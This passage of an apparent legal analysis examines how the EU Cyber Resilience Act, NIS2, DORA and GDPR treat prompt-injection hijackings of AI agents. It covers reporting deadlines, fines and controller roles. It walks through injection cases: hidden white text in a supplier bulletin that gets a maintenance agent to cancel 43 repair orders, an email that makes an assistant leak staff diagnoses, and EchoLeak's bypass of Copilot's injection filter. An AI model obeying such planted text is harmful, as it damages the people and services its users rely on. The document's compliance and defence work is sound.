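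Manufacturers have a little more leeway when they discover a vulnerability just before a release. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) explains that they may weigh its severity and ease of exploitation against a genuine reason for fixing it slightly later, such as a coming update that would repair several flaws at once. That might excuse a short delay in closing one route, but it would not excuse selling an agent for years with a route that the integrator knows about and could close by removing a permission.

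On this reading, an agent can meet Annex I even if its model remains susceptible to injection, provided the integrator has closed the damaging routes it knows about and limited what an attacker could achieve through an unknown one. An authority could argue more strictly that any measurable rate of successful injection proves a known vulnerability is exploitable. The Commission's treatment of residual risk makes that unlikely, but neither the Act nor the guidance sets an acceptable rate. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), no harmonised standard under the CRA had appeared in the Official Journal by that date, so no manufacturer could use one to gain a presumption of conformity.

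### Reporting since September 2026

The duty to report under Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026, fifteen months before the other main duties take effect. It covers actively exploited vulnerabilities in a product and severe incidents that affect its security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the timetable.

| Stage | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
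|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective measure is available | Within a month of the 72-hour notification |

Manufacturers file each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) for the country of the manufacturer's main establishment and, except in special circumstances, to ENISA at the same time. The public does not receive it, although Brombach (2026) calls it a public report in *CRA Reporting*. Article 14 separately requires the manufacturer to tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it.

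A vulnerability counts as actively exploited once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Khan's experiments would not have qualified, because he worked on his own copy and meant no harm. Schutzwerk reports that Germany's BSI said similarly in September that a published method of attack is not enough if nobody has observed an attack. A user who injects instructions into their own agent would not trigger the duty either, because the system's owner has consented.

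Evidence will be the main difficulty in most hijackings. After a successful injection, the manufacturer may see only a user asking for a summary and an agent sending a file, both of which look normal. Under the guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment establishes exploitation with "a reasonable degree of certainty". It must make that assessment without delay once it has grounds for suspicion. An integrator that keeps no record of which text led to which action may never reach that certainty, and so may never have to report.

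#### The Cline incident under these rules

The reporting duty did not exist when the Cline incident happened. If the same events took place in February 2027 and Cline counted as a manufacturer, the injection flaw itself would probably not be reportable as an exploited vulnerability. The flaw was in the agent Cline ran for itself, not in the tool users installed. Under the Commission's guidance, the internal systems a company uses to build and release software are also not remote data processing, so they do not become part of the product on that basis.

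The duty to report severe incidents would apply instead. Under Article 14(5), an incident is severe if, among other things, it has led or could lead to malicious code in a product or in users' systems. Brombach notes that an incident inside a company's development environment counts if it could compromise products already in use. A thief with a working publishing token could do that. Cline's argument that OpenClaw is a legitimate program would not help, because the test includes what the incident could have caused.

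Cline knew of the unauthorised release by 11:23 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, when it published a corrected version. It would have had to send an early warning by the same time the next day, a fuller notification by 20 February, and a final report about a month after that.

The reporting period might have started a week earlier, because the anonymous message of 10 February gave Cline a reason to check whether its credentials still worked. If Cline had found that a stranger held a live token, it would have had a severe incident to report before any user was affected. But it believed it had revoked the token, so it was arguably not yet aware of the incident. Article 14 depends on what a manufacturer knows and does not expressly cover what it should have known. A poor investigation can therefore postpone the deadline, although an authority could still object that the company had not assessed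 the warning properly. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the reporting platform does not record when a manufacturer became aware, so companies will have to prove this from their own records.

#### Flaws that begin in someone else's component

Under the guidance, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability that originates in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Schutzwerk breaks this into three questions: whether the product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach it there, and whether someone is exploiting it there.

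Attackers might find wording that reliably hijacks agents built on one popular model, and use it against company A's coding agent. If company B sells an agent based on the same model, it must investigate and protect its users, but it does not have to report until somebody hijacks its own product. It may report voluntarily, and there is a good case for doing so, because the CSIRTs would learn of the shared weakness sooner.

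Company A would still have to report the exploitation if it mainly blamed the model provider, because the exploitation took place in company A's product. Mainly blaming the provider would often be wrong as well. If the attack worked because company A let its agent run commands without approval, part of the vulnerability is company A's own design. The same was true of Cline's issue-reading agent. Anthropic supplied the model, but Cline had opened the agent to anyone with a GitHub account and given it powerful tools.

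Under Article 13(6), which applies from December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it "upstream" to whoever makes or maintains the component. Under the guidance, the manufacturer need not do this if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows. Every model provider knows about injection in general, so a generic report would add nothing. The integrator should use the provider's reporting channel to send specific wording that defeats the model's current defences.

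### The main duties from December 2027

The requirements of Annex I and most of the remaining provisions take effect on 11 December 2027. An agent's manufacturer will then have to assess its cybersecurity risks, keep technical documentation, declare that the product conforms and attach the CE marking, a label required by many EU safety laws. Most manufacturers can assess conformity themselves, but browsers and some other products face stricter procedures. A company that sells an AI browser may therefore have more to do than one that sells an extension for an existing browser.

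The manufacturer must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which includes providing security updates and testing the product regularly. The minimum period is five years, or the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. According to Orrick, repeating the same tests is not enough, because manufacturers must consider whether new threats call for new tests. This is essential for injection, because test results go out of date as attackers improve.

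Annex I will also require manufacturers to have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports and an address for sending them. These requirements are meant to prevent failures like Cline's failure to answer Khan's messages. His case does not fit perfectly, because he was reporting a flaw in Cline's internal systems. But manufacturers must take their risk assessment into account during production and delivery as well as design, and an authority could reasonably regard an unguarded route to the publishing credentials as a failure in production.

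An agent on the market before 11 December 2027 falls under the new requirements only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. Orrick adds that even then the maker need not bring the whole product into compliance. But the duty to report applies to both old and new products, and it continues after the support period ends.

Coding agents change so often that the exemption may not last long. According to Addleshaw Goddard, an update can be a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or introduces risks that the original assessment did not foresee, for example by altering data flows or adding interfaces that outsiders can reach. Letting a coding agent browse the web would probably qualify, because it exposes the agent to text from a new set of strangers. Swapping the model is a less clear case, because it might make the agent harder or easier to hijack, and the integrator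 would have to test the agent to find out.

### Fines under the Act

Article 64 sets the maximum fines. In each row, the higher of the two figures applies.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Annex I, or the manufacturer's duties in Articles 13 and 14 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other obligations, such as those of importers and distributors | €10 million or 2% |
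| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €5 million or 1% |

Micro and small enterprises cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can be fined for other failures to report. National authorities can also order a manufacturer to correct a product, or restrict or withdraw it. For the manufacturer of an agent with millions of users, these measures might be a stronger threat than the fine.

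Under Article 71, the duty to report in Article 14 applies from September 2026, while Article 64, which provides for fines, applies with the rest of the Act from December 2027. A manufacturer that conceals a hijacking in early 2027 would breach Article 14, but on this wording it would not face a fine under the CRA at that time. Other laws might still penalise the concealment.

### How the Act can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity rule

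Some agents are subject to both the CRA and Article 15 of the AI Act. The screening agent in Lyon would be one, if the integrator supplied it as a program that the supermarket chain installs. To avoid duplicate examinations, Article 12 of the CRA lets compliance with the CRA count as compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. In July 2026, the EU added a matching provision to the AI Act as Article 42(3).

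The integrator must meet three conditions. The agent must meet the product requirements in Annex I, the company's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must meet that annex's requirements for them, and the EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces a recital confirming that the benefit covers only what the declaration covers.

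Because of that last condition, a declaration that covered only passwords, encryption and updates would not be enough. The integrator would still have to prove under Article 15 that the agent can withstand a doctored CV. The rule mostly saves paperwork. It also covers only cybersecurity, so the integrator must still meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness, run the AI Act's risk management process and give the chain proper instructions.

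If the chain uses the screening agent only through a website, the CRA normally does not apply, so the integrator cannot rely on Article 12 and has to show compliance with Article 15 directly. The AI Act's rules for recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, nine days before the main part of the CRA.

The recital in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the new Article 42(3) as making the existing link more visible without changing how the two laws interact. Neither law explains how a declaration should show resistance to injection. The European Commission said in the March draft of its CRA guidance that it might address the overlap with the AI Act in a later document. Until it does, an integrator that relies on Article 12 would be wise to include its injection tests and the limits on the agent's permissions in the technical file that supports the declaration.

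## NIS2 applied to an electricity company that runs an agent

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates what a company supplies to others, so a firm that only uses an agent has no duties under it. NIS2, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), applies to such a firm if it runs an important service in a sector such as energy, health or drinking water.

Suppose an electricity distributor in Liège, with 600 employees and a turnover of €140 million, buys a maintenance agent from an integrator. The agent reads inspection reports and suppliers' documents, and it can create, reschedule and cancel repair orders in the company's planning system. On Monday it reads a service bulletin from a supplier of circuit breakers. Someone has tampered with the file on the supplier's server and added an instruction in white text for any AI system to treat open orders for one type of breaker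 as duplicates and cancel them. The agent cancels 43 orders, including one for a faulty breaker at a substation that supplies a hospital. Nobody notices until Tuesday morning, when a repair crew asks about its missing job.

### Why the duty falls on the electricity company

NIS2 generally covers medium-sized and larger organisations of the types listed in its two annexes, and Annex I includes electricity distributors. The company in Liège is larger than medium-sized, so it is an "essential entity". A medium-sized distributor would normally be an "important entity", with the same security duties but lighter supervision.

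Article 21 requires both kinds of entity to manage the risks to the systems they "use for their operations or for the provision of their services". The distributor uses the agent, so the duty applies even though the integrator wrote the agent and another company trained the model, and regardless of whose servers the agent runs on. A contract with the integrator may let the distributor recover some of its losses, but it cannot transfer the duty.

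The distributor therefore has more to do than the supermarket chain in Lyon, whose security duties under the AI Act consisted largely of following the integrator's instructions. Under NIS2, the distributor has to assess the risk itself. Even if the maintenance agent's manual never mentions hidden text, the distributor has to consider what a malicious document could make the agent do.

The AI Act would add duties if the agent were a safety component of the electricity grid, but software that schedules repairs probably is not one. For agents that fall under both the AI Act and NIS2, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025) finds that the two laws overlap most in incident reporting and supply-chain risk. An EU network code also sets cybersecurity rules for companies that matter to cross-border electricity flows.

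### What Article 21 requires for the agent

Article 21(2) lists ten kinds of measure that every entity must take. It does not mention AI, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Measure | What it could mean for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis | List everything the agent can change, and treat suppliers' documents as untrusted text |
| Incident handling | Keep logs that link each cancellation to what the agent had just read |
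| Business continuity | Be able to restore many cancelled orders at once |
| Supply-chain security | Agree with the integrator on test results, notice of model changes and help after an incident |
| Checks on effectiveness | Plant harmless hidden instructions in test documents |
| Access control | Let the agent propose cancellations, and have a planner confirm them |

Access control would have made the most difference in Liège. The agent may need to cancel a genuine duplicate, but it has no obvious reason to cancel 43 orders at once. A limit of, say, five cancellations a day without approval would have caused the planners little inconvenience. Mishcon de Reya recommend giving an agent credentials only for a specific action, and monitoring its activity in a way that distinguishes it from a person's. If the agent had used a planner's account, the distributor might have spent Tuesday questioning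 the planner about the cancellations.

Article 21(3) requires an entity securing its supply chain to consider the vulnerabilities and security practices of each *direct* supplier. The distributor's direct suppliers include the integrator and the maker of the circuit breakers. A security team could easily overlook the maker because it sells hardware, but its document carried the attack. The model provider usually isn't a direct supplier, since its contract is with the integrator, so the distributor will have to learn about the model's weaknesses from the integrator, if the integrator knows them.

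There is little official guidance on agents in critical infrastructure. In December 2025 the German and Dutch cybersecurity agencies joined American, Australian and other agencies in publishing principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advised against letting language models make safety decisions in these systems. A maintenance planner does not control the equipment directly, but cancelling the repair of a faulty breaker comes close to a safety decision. The principles are not binding under NIS2, though an authority could use them as evidence of good practice.

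### Management and fines

Under Article 20, an entity's management body must approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee their implementation, and its members must take training. The directors in Liège do not have to approve each piece of software. But if the maintenance department connected an agent to the planning system and nobody assessed the risk, they would need to explain how they missed this in their oversight.

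The same article requires member states to ensure that management bodies "can be held liable" when the entity breaches Article 21. It leaves the form of that liability to national law and does not give the hospital a right to compensation from the directors.

| | Essential entity | Important entity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Inspections and audits, including random checks | Action once there is evidence or some indication of a breach |
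| Maximum fine that national law must allow | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | At least €7 million or 1.4%, whichever is higher |
| Temporary ban on a chief executive | Possible, if the company misses a final deadline to fix its failings | The directive does not require this power |

For the distributor, 2% of turnover is €2.8 million, so the €10 million figure applies. The percentage gives a higher figure only when turnover exceeds €500 million, counting the whole group's turnover if the company belongs to one. NIS2 sets these figures as minimums for each country's maximum fine, and a member state may set a higher maximum.

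These fines are for breaching Article 21 or 23, and a hijacking does not by itself prove either breach. If the attack also exposed personal data and a data protection authority had already fined the company for the same conduct, the NIS2 authority could not fine it again, but could still order it to fix its systems.

### Whether a hijacking without a break-in is an "incident"

The attacker in Liège did not steal an account, and the agent had permission to cancel orders. A lawyer for the distributor might argue that nothing was compromised, because the planning system accurately recorded what an authorised program did.

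The definition in Article 6 does not support this. It covers events that compromise data or services, for example by damaging their integrity or authenticity, even if nobody gained unauthorised access. The company wanted the repairs done, but a stranger got the orders cancelled. The data therefore no longer reflected the company's decisions, which is a loss of integrity in any ordinary sense. Authenticity was arguably lost too, since the cancellations looked as if they came from the company.

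NIS2 also takes an "all-hazards approach", which the Commission interprets as including human error and natural phenomena as well as malicious acts. With a scope that broad, it would be odd to exclude an attack carried out through a legitimate account.

### Whether the incident is "significant"

The distributor must report only significant incidents. Article 23(3) defines these as incidents that have caused, or could cause, "severe operational disruption of the services or financial loss" for the distributor, or considerable damage to other people. The wording doesn't make clear whether the financial loss must also be severe. It probably must, because otherwise the distributor would have to report the loss of a few euros.

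| What happens in Liège | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| A planner refuses to confirm the cancellations | Near miss, which the company may report voluntarily |
| The agent cancels three orders to trim hedges, and a planner restores them the same day | Incident, but not significant |
| The agent cancels 43 orders, and staff restore them before any equipment fails | Probably a significant incident, because of the substation |
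| The breaker fails and the hospital loses its mains supply | Significant incident |

The third row is the difficult case. Almost any cancelled repair could cause an outage if enough else went wrong, so "capable" needs some limit. A sensible test is whether the agent's action could realistically have led to serious disruption, given the state of the equipment at the time. Here it could have, because the company already knew the breaker was faulty. The answer should not change because the crew happened to ask about its job, since the duty is meant to warn others early.

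### The timetable for reporting

The report goes to the national incident response team (CSIRT) or, in some countries, to another authority. The deadlines run from when the entity becomes aware of the significant incident. For digital companies, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines awareness as reasonable certainty after an initial assessment, the same test as in the guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. The regulation does not bind an electricity company, but it interprets the same article of NIS2. Suppose the distributor's staff find the white text and the list of cancellations at 2 p.m. on Tuesday.

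| Step | Latest time under Article 23 | In Liège |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning, indicating any suspicion of a malicious act | 24 hours after becoming aware | Wednesday, 2 p.m. |
| Notification with an initial assessment of severity and impact | 72 hours after becoming aware | Friday, 2 p.m. |
| Final report, including the likely root cause | One month after the notification | A month after Friday's notification |

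The company must also tell its customers, where appropriate, if the incident is likely to affect their supply. The CSIRT should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and can advise on how to limit the damage. Notifying does not in itself increase the company's liability.

The final report could be hard to write if the agent's logs record 43 cancellations but not the document that prompted them, because the company may be unable to distinguish an injection from an ordinary mistake by the model. The CSIRT then could not warn other distributors that had received the same bulletin. The integrator may also have to file a separate manufacturer's report under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that governments had agreed their position on simpler cyber reporting rules. The Commission had proposed a single entry point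 for these reports.

### When NIS2 also covers the integrator or the model provider

NIS2 does not list building agents or training models among the activities it covers. A company that does either can still fall under the directive because of how it delivers its product, if it is at least medium-sized.

An integrator that hosts the agent on its own servers is probably a cloud computing service provider. The directive defines a cloud service as one that gives remote, on-demand access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", and its recital 33 includes software as a service. An integrator that installs the agent at the distributor and maintains it may be a managed service provider, since that term covers installing, operating or maintaining applications for a customer, even remotely. An integrator that sells a program for the customer to run without further help is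 neither.

A model provider that sells access over an interface also looks like a cloud provider, because thousands of customers share its pool of processors. The provider could object that its customers buy text and do not administer computing resources. That objection is weaker when customers can choose capacity or host their own trained versions of the model. A company that only publishes a model's weights does not provide a cloud service.

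NIS2 makes each company responsible for the systems it uses, so the distributor keeps its obligations even when the directive also covers the integrator. A single hidden sentence can therefore lead to investigations of both companies under the directive.

#### What the Implementing Regulation adds

Cloud and managed service providers must follow the technical requirements in the annex to the European Commission's Implementing Regulation. Where a requirement applies only "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible", a company that skips it must document why. According to the recitals, access policies should cover applications as well as people, and contracts with direct suppliers should contain adequate security clauses. For a hosted agent, the model provider is usually a direct supplier of the integrator.

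The recitals also describe a company's options as avoiding a risk, reducing it or, "in exceptional cases", accepting it. Some risk of injection always remains, so an integrator will have to accept it. On this wording, the integrator should first seriously try to reduce the risk and be able to show what it tried.

The regulation replaces the vague test for a significant incident with specific criteria. A company has to report an incident that meets any one of them. The main criteria for cloud and managed service providers are below.

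| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Direct financial loss to the provider, actual or possible | More than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower |
| Service completely unavailable | More than 30 minutes |
| Service partly unavailable | More than 5% of EU users or 1 million, whichever is smaller, for over an hour |
| Data compromised by a suspected malicious act | No minimum |
| Data compromised in any other way | More than 5% of EU users or 1 million, whichever is smaller |
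| Recurring incidents | At least two in six months, with the same apparent root cause and a combined loss above the first threshold |

Death, considerable harm to health and the possible theft of the provider's trade secrets also count. So does malicious and unauthorised access that could severely disrupt operations, but a hijacking does not clearly meet that criterion because the agent's access was authorised.

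The row with no minimum matters most for injection. If the integrator hosts both the agent and the planning system, it appears to have a duty to report a loss of integrity in a single customer's orders, even if they concerned only hedges and the distributor would not have to report the hijacking. If the orders were in the distributor's own system, the integrator could argue that they were not data "related to the provision of" its cloud service.

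How the rule on recurring incidents applies depends on what counts as the same root cause. Two attacks through the same kind of PDF clearly share one. If the root cause were susceptibility to injection in general, every hijacking of every customer would count together. The relevant loss is the provider's own, which includes compensation to customers, lost revenue and the cost of investigating, but not fines.

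### Banks and other financial firms

Most of this would change if the hijacked agent belonged to a bank. Under Article 4 of NIS2, a sector-specific EU law replaces NIS2's security and reporting rules if its own are at least equivalent. Article 4 does not name any such law, but the text of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, classifies it as one for financial firms.

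Under Article 28 of DORA, a financial firm that buys technology services likewise remains fully responsible for complying with the law. It must also keep a register of all its contracts for these services, showing which ones support critical or important functions, and give it to the supervisor on request. A bank that subscribes to a hosted agent therefore has to list the integrator in its register. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the bank must also use the standard form to list the subcontractors that underpin the service, which could include the model provider. A supervisor could compare registers to see how many banks depend on the same model, but NIS2 gives authorities no equivalent for electricity companies.

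Banks also have less time to report. They must report an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) bases the classification on factors such as the clients affected, the duration, any data losses and the criticality of the services. DORA sets no EU-wide maximum fine for a bank, so national law determines the amount.

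European supervisors can also directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Banks often use language models through these cloud companies, but no company on the list had model development as its main business.

### Countries that have not transposed the directive

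NIS2 is a directive, so it creates duties for companies only once national law transposes it. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to do this. Belgium met the deadline, but most countries did not. According to the security vendor Bright Defense's *NIS2 Addresses EU Compliance Gaps*, the Commission opened proceedings against 23 member states in November 2024 and sent further warnings to 19 in May 2025. The News International's *EU takes Ireland, Spain, France and Netherlands to court over cybersecurity rules* (2026) reports that the Commission referred the last four to the Court of Justice in July 2026.

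Until a country transposes NIS2, its authorities cannot enforce Article 21 against a private electricity company, because a state may not rely on its own failure to transpose the directive. Older national rules on security continue to apply until then.

Ireland's delay could affect customers elsewhere. A cloud or managed service provider answers to the country where it mainly makes its cybersecurity decisions. If it makes them outside the EU, it answers to the EU country where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, if there is none, the one where it has its largest office. For several American technology companies, that country may be Ireland. Ireland was still non-compliant in August 2026 and could face a penalty from the court, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026). If the integrator in this case ran its security from Dublin, it might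 have no enforceable duties under NIS2, even though the Belgian distributor it supplies would.

### The proposed amendment

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (January 2026) would simplify NIS2. None of the changes it lists concerns AI agents specifically, but several would affect the case in Liège.

The largest change is a new category of "small mid-caps". heise online's *Cybersecurity* gives the limits as fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. With 600 employees and a turnover of €140 million, the distributor would normally become an important entity. Its duties under Article 21 would stay the same, but authorities would act only on signs of non-compliance, and the minimum ceiling for its fine would fall from €10 million to €7 million. Belgium could still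 classify it as essential because of its regional importance.

The directive would apply to electricity producers only if their total capacity is above 1 megawatt, which would exempt companies that just have some solar panels. This exemption would not cover distributors.

The Commission would also issue guidelines on the security questionnaires that entities send to their suppliers, which now come in many formats. A small integrator could then prepare one set of answers for all its customers, though this would be of little value for agents unless the standard questions covered injection tests and permissions. Entities could also obtain a certificate of their overall security, which would spare them some audits but not remove their responsibility. Member states could no longer add their own technical rules where the Commission has adopted detailed ones, as it has for cloud providers.

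Progress has been slow, and the NIS2 changes are unlikely to apply to the distributor before 2028. According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026), national governments were due to begin examining them only at the end of May, and Ireland planned to continue the work during its presidency in the second half of the year. *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported a provisional timetable for the accompanying revision of the Cybersecurity Act, with votes in the European Parliament's industry committee in January 2027 and in plenary that March. Parliament and Council would then have to agree on a text, and member states would have a year to transpose it, according to the National Law Review.

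## The GDPR applied to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

NIS2 covers only certain sectors, but the GDPR applies to almost any company that lets an agent read its email, because email contains a lot of personal data. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the GDPR has no exception for software that people only use remotely. EchoLeak, a flaw in a remotely run assistant, is a good test of the GDPR because the data could have leaked but apparently never did.

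### What EchoLeak could expose

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's own documents and messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a stranger could make Copilot leak this material by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attack could expose anything the model was working with when it answered. This included the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mailbox, files, company sites and Teams chats.

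The researchers described the attack as "zero-click" because the user did not have to open the email or follow a link, but the user did have to use Copilot. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began when the user asked about a topic that the email mentioned, such as the company's leave policy. Copilot found the email while looking for an answer and followed the instructions in it. The user's browser then sent the data out automatically as it displayed the reply.

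Microsoft already had a filter for injections and restrictions on outside links, but the attack got past both. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The patch was ready in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. Kundu reports in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that the repair took nearly five months, partly because more flaws were discovered in May.

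There is no sign that anyone exploited EchoLeak. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's advisory said nobody had, and Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The American cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the public vulnerability record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since Microsoft ran the service and would have held most of the evidence.

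### A vulnerability is not yet a personal data breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security leading to" the destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data. EchoLeak could have led to disclosure, but on the available evidence it did not. It was therefore not a personal data breach, so neither Microsoft nor its customers had to notify anyone under the GDPR.

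The flaw's severity does not change this. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, but these scores measure what an attacker could do to a system. The GDPR's duties to notify depend on what has happened to personal data and what that means for the people concerned.

The duty to keep data secure, by contrast, applies before anything goes wrong. A data protection authority could have investigated whether Copilot's defences in early 2025 were appropriate, even without finding a victim.

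Customers used Copilot for months without knowing about the flaw. Article 28 entitles them to the information they need to show that a supplier meets its obligations, but it is hard to read this as a duty to announce flaws before repairing them. An announcement would have told attackers where to look, and Ravia believes that no setting available to customers could have prevented the attack. Microsoft also waited until it had fully mitigated a later Copilot flaw before telling customers about it in a June 2026 notice, *CVE-2026-42824*.

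### Whether obeying injected text is a "breach of security"

Suppose an attacker had found a similar flaw first. An insurance broker in Valencia uses an assistant that another integrator built and hosts. On Monday 2 March 2026, the personnel manager asks it how much parental leave staff can take. The assistant retrieves a stranger's email along with the staff handbook, and its answer sends the stranger's server the names and diagnoses of 40 employees who have been on sick leave.

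This is clearly an unauthorised disclosure, but the integrator could deny that there was a breach of *security*, much as the distributor in Liège might deny that there was an incident. The integrator could argue that the access controls worked, because the personnel manager was entitled to open every file, and that the assistant merely gave a bad answer.

The GDPR uses "security" more broadly than that. Article 5(1)(f) includes protection against "unauthorised or unlawful processing", and nobody at the broker authorised sending diagnoses to a stranger. In an example published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, a caller poses as a customer and persuades a telephone company's call centre to send the customer's bills to a new email address. The EDPB treats this as a personal data breach, even though the employee who makes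 the change is authorised to do so. An assistant that a stranger deceives in writing is in much the same position as that employee.

On this reading, the phrase "breach of security" still limits which unauthorised disclosures the definition covers, because it excludes those a company makes on purpose. A broker that sold its staff's medical records, for example, would be breaking the law, but its security would not have failed.

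The same test gives different results for other hijackings.

| What the hijacked assistant does | Is it a personal data breach? |
|---|---|
| Sends out a price list that mentions no people | No, though the broker may have lost a trade secret |
| Sends out the diagnoses | Yes, an unauthorised disclosure |
| Changes the bank details in a customer's file | Yes, an alteration |
| Deletes customers' files, which staff restore within the hour | Yes, a temporary loss, but probably not one the broker must report |
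| Retrieves the email and ignores its instructions | No |

A company can also have a personal data breach without violating the GDPR, since a breach can happen even when security is good enough.

### Controller, processor or neither

The GDPR assigns duties according to who decides why and how an organisation uses personal data. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, a 71-page guide that treats an agent as one of the means a controller uses to do its work. The broker remains the controller when it replaces a clerk with an agent, as it would if it hired an outside firm to do the clerk's job.

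The suppliers' roles depend mainly on whose servers receive the data. The first four rows below apply the AEPD's approach to common arrangements, and the last follows from Article 28(10).

| Arrangement | Integrator | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| The customer runs everything, including the model, on its own machines | Neither | Neither |
| The integrator hosts both the agent and the model | Processor | Neither |
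| The integrator hosts the agent and sends text to the model provider | Processor | Sub-processor |
| The customer runs the agent and sends text to the model provider | Neither | Processor |
| A supplier decides to train its own models on the customer's data | Controller for that use, if it is the supplier | Controller for that use, if it is the supplier |

EchoLeak belongs in the second row. Copilot used OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, but ran them within Microsoft's own cloud, according to Microsoft's product documentation. OpenAI had trained the model that followed the injected instructions, but it had no role under the GDPR in processing customers' email. Since January 2026, Microsoft has also offered Anthropic's models in Copilot with Anthropic as a sub-processor, which is the arrangement in the third row.

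A hijacking does not change these roles. The stranger decides what to do with the stolen diagnoses, and so becomes a controller of them and breaches many of the GDPR's rules. The integrator did not choose the stranger's purpose, so it does not become a controller just because its software followed the stranger's instructions.

#### What Article 28 requires between the companies

A controller may use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of compliance, and must have a contract with each. The contract must oblige the processor to act only on documented instructions, keep the data secure and help the controller deal with breaches. The processor may bring in a sub-processor only with the controller's authorisation. The processor must impose the same data protection duties on the sub-processor and remains fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

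A signed contract may not be enough for an agent. The AEPD says controllers may need evidence beyond the formal requirements, such as tests and a study of incidents that other controllers have reported, depending on the effect on people. It also warns that online service suppliers often change their terms or the service without notice. For the broker, "sufficient guarantees" would plausibly include injection tests and notice of model changes, as in Liège.

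### How the security duty divides

Article 32 imposes the duty of appropriate security on the controller and the processor separately, so the integrator has this duty whatever the contract says. EchoLeak is a hard case for the customer, because the flaw was in Copilot and no setting would have prevented the attack. A customer could still have limited the damage by restricting which staff could read sensitive data such as personnel files, because Copilot could fetch only what the user was allowed to open. The AEPD similarly asks controllers to define which data sources an agent may use for each purpose, on a "need to know" basis.

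The AEPD also presents a "Rule of 2" as a minimum threshold. The rule began in 2021 as a guideline for browser security, and Meta among others has adapted it for agents. Without human supervision, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes material that could come from an attacker;
- it can reach sensitive information;
- it takes actions automatically.

A customer that applied the rule to Copilot in early 2025 could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. Copilot read email from strangers and could access sensitive files, but it seemed only to show answers to employees. EchoLeak let attackers extract data when Copilot displayed an answer. The rule works only if someone knows every route by which data can leave, and for a hosted assistant, that someone is realistically the integrator. This is a good reason to expect more of the integrator than of the customer under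 Article 32, although the AEPD does not draw that conclusion.

The AEPD lists injection among the threats from unauthorised processing and describes a "zero-click" attack much like the hidden text in the Antwerp shelving brochure. It tells controllers to assume that failures will happen and to plan how to limit them. It also lists making the user or the human supervisor responsible for everything as a threat, so it offers little support to an integrator that merely told customers to check each answer.

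The AEPD's guidance is meant to help controllers manage risk and does not rule on whether any particular product complies. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which no longer applies EU law, had already published a similar analysis, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. Neither document is binding, but a company in Spain that ignored the AEPD's advice would have trouble convincing the regulator that its security was appropriate.

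### When each company is "aware" of a breach

Under Article 33, a controller must notify its data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people. A processor must tell the controller about any breach "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it, whatever the level of risk.

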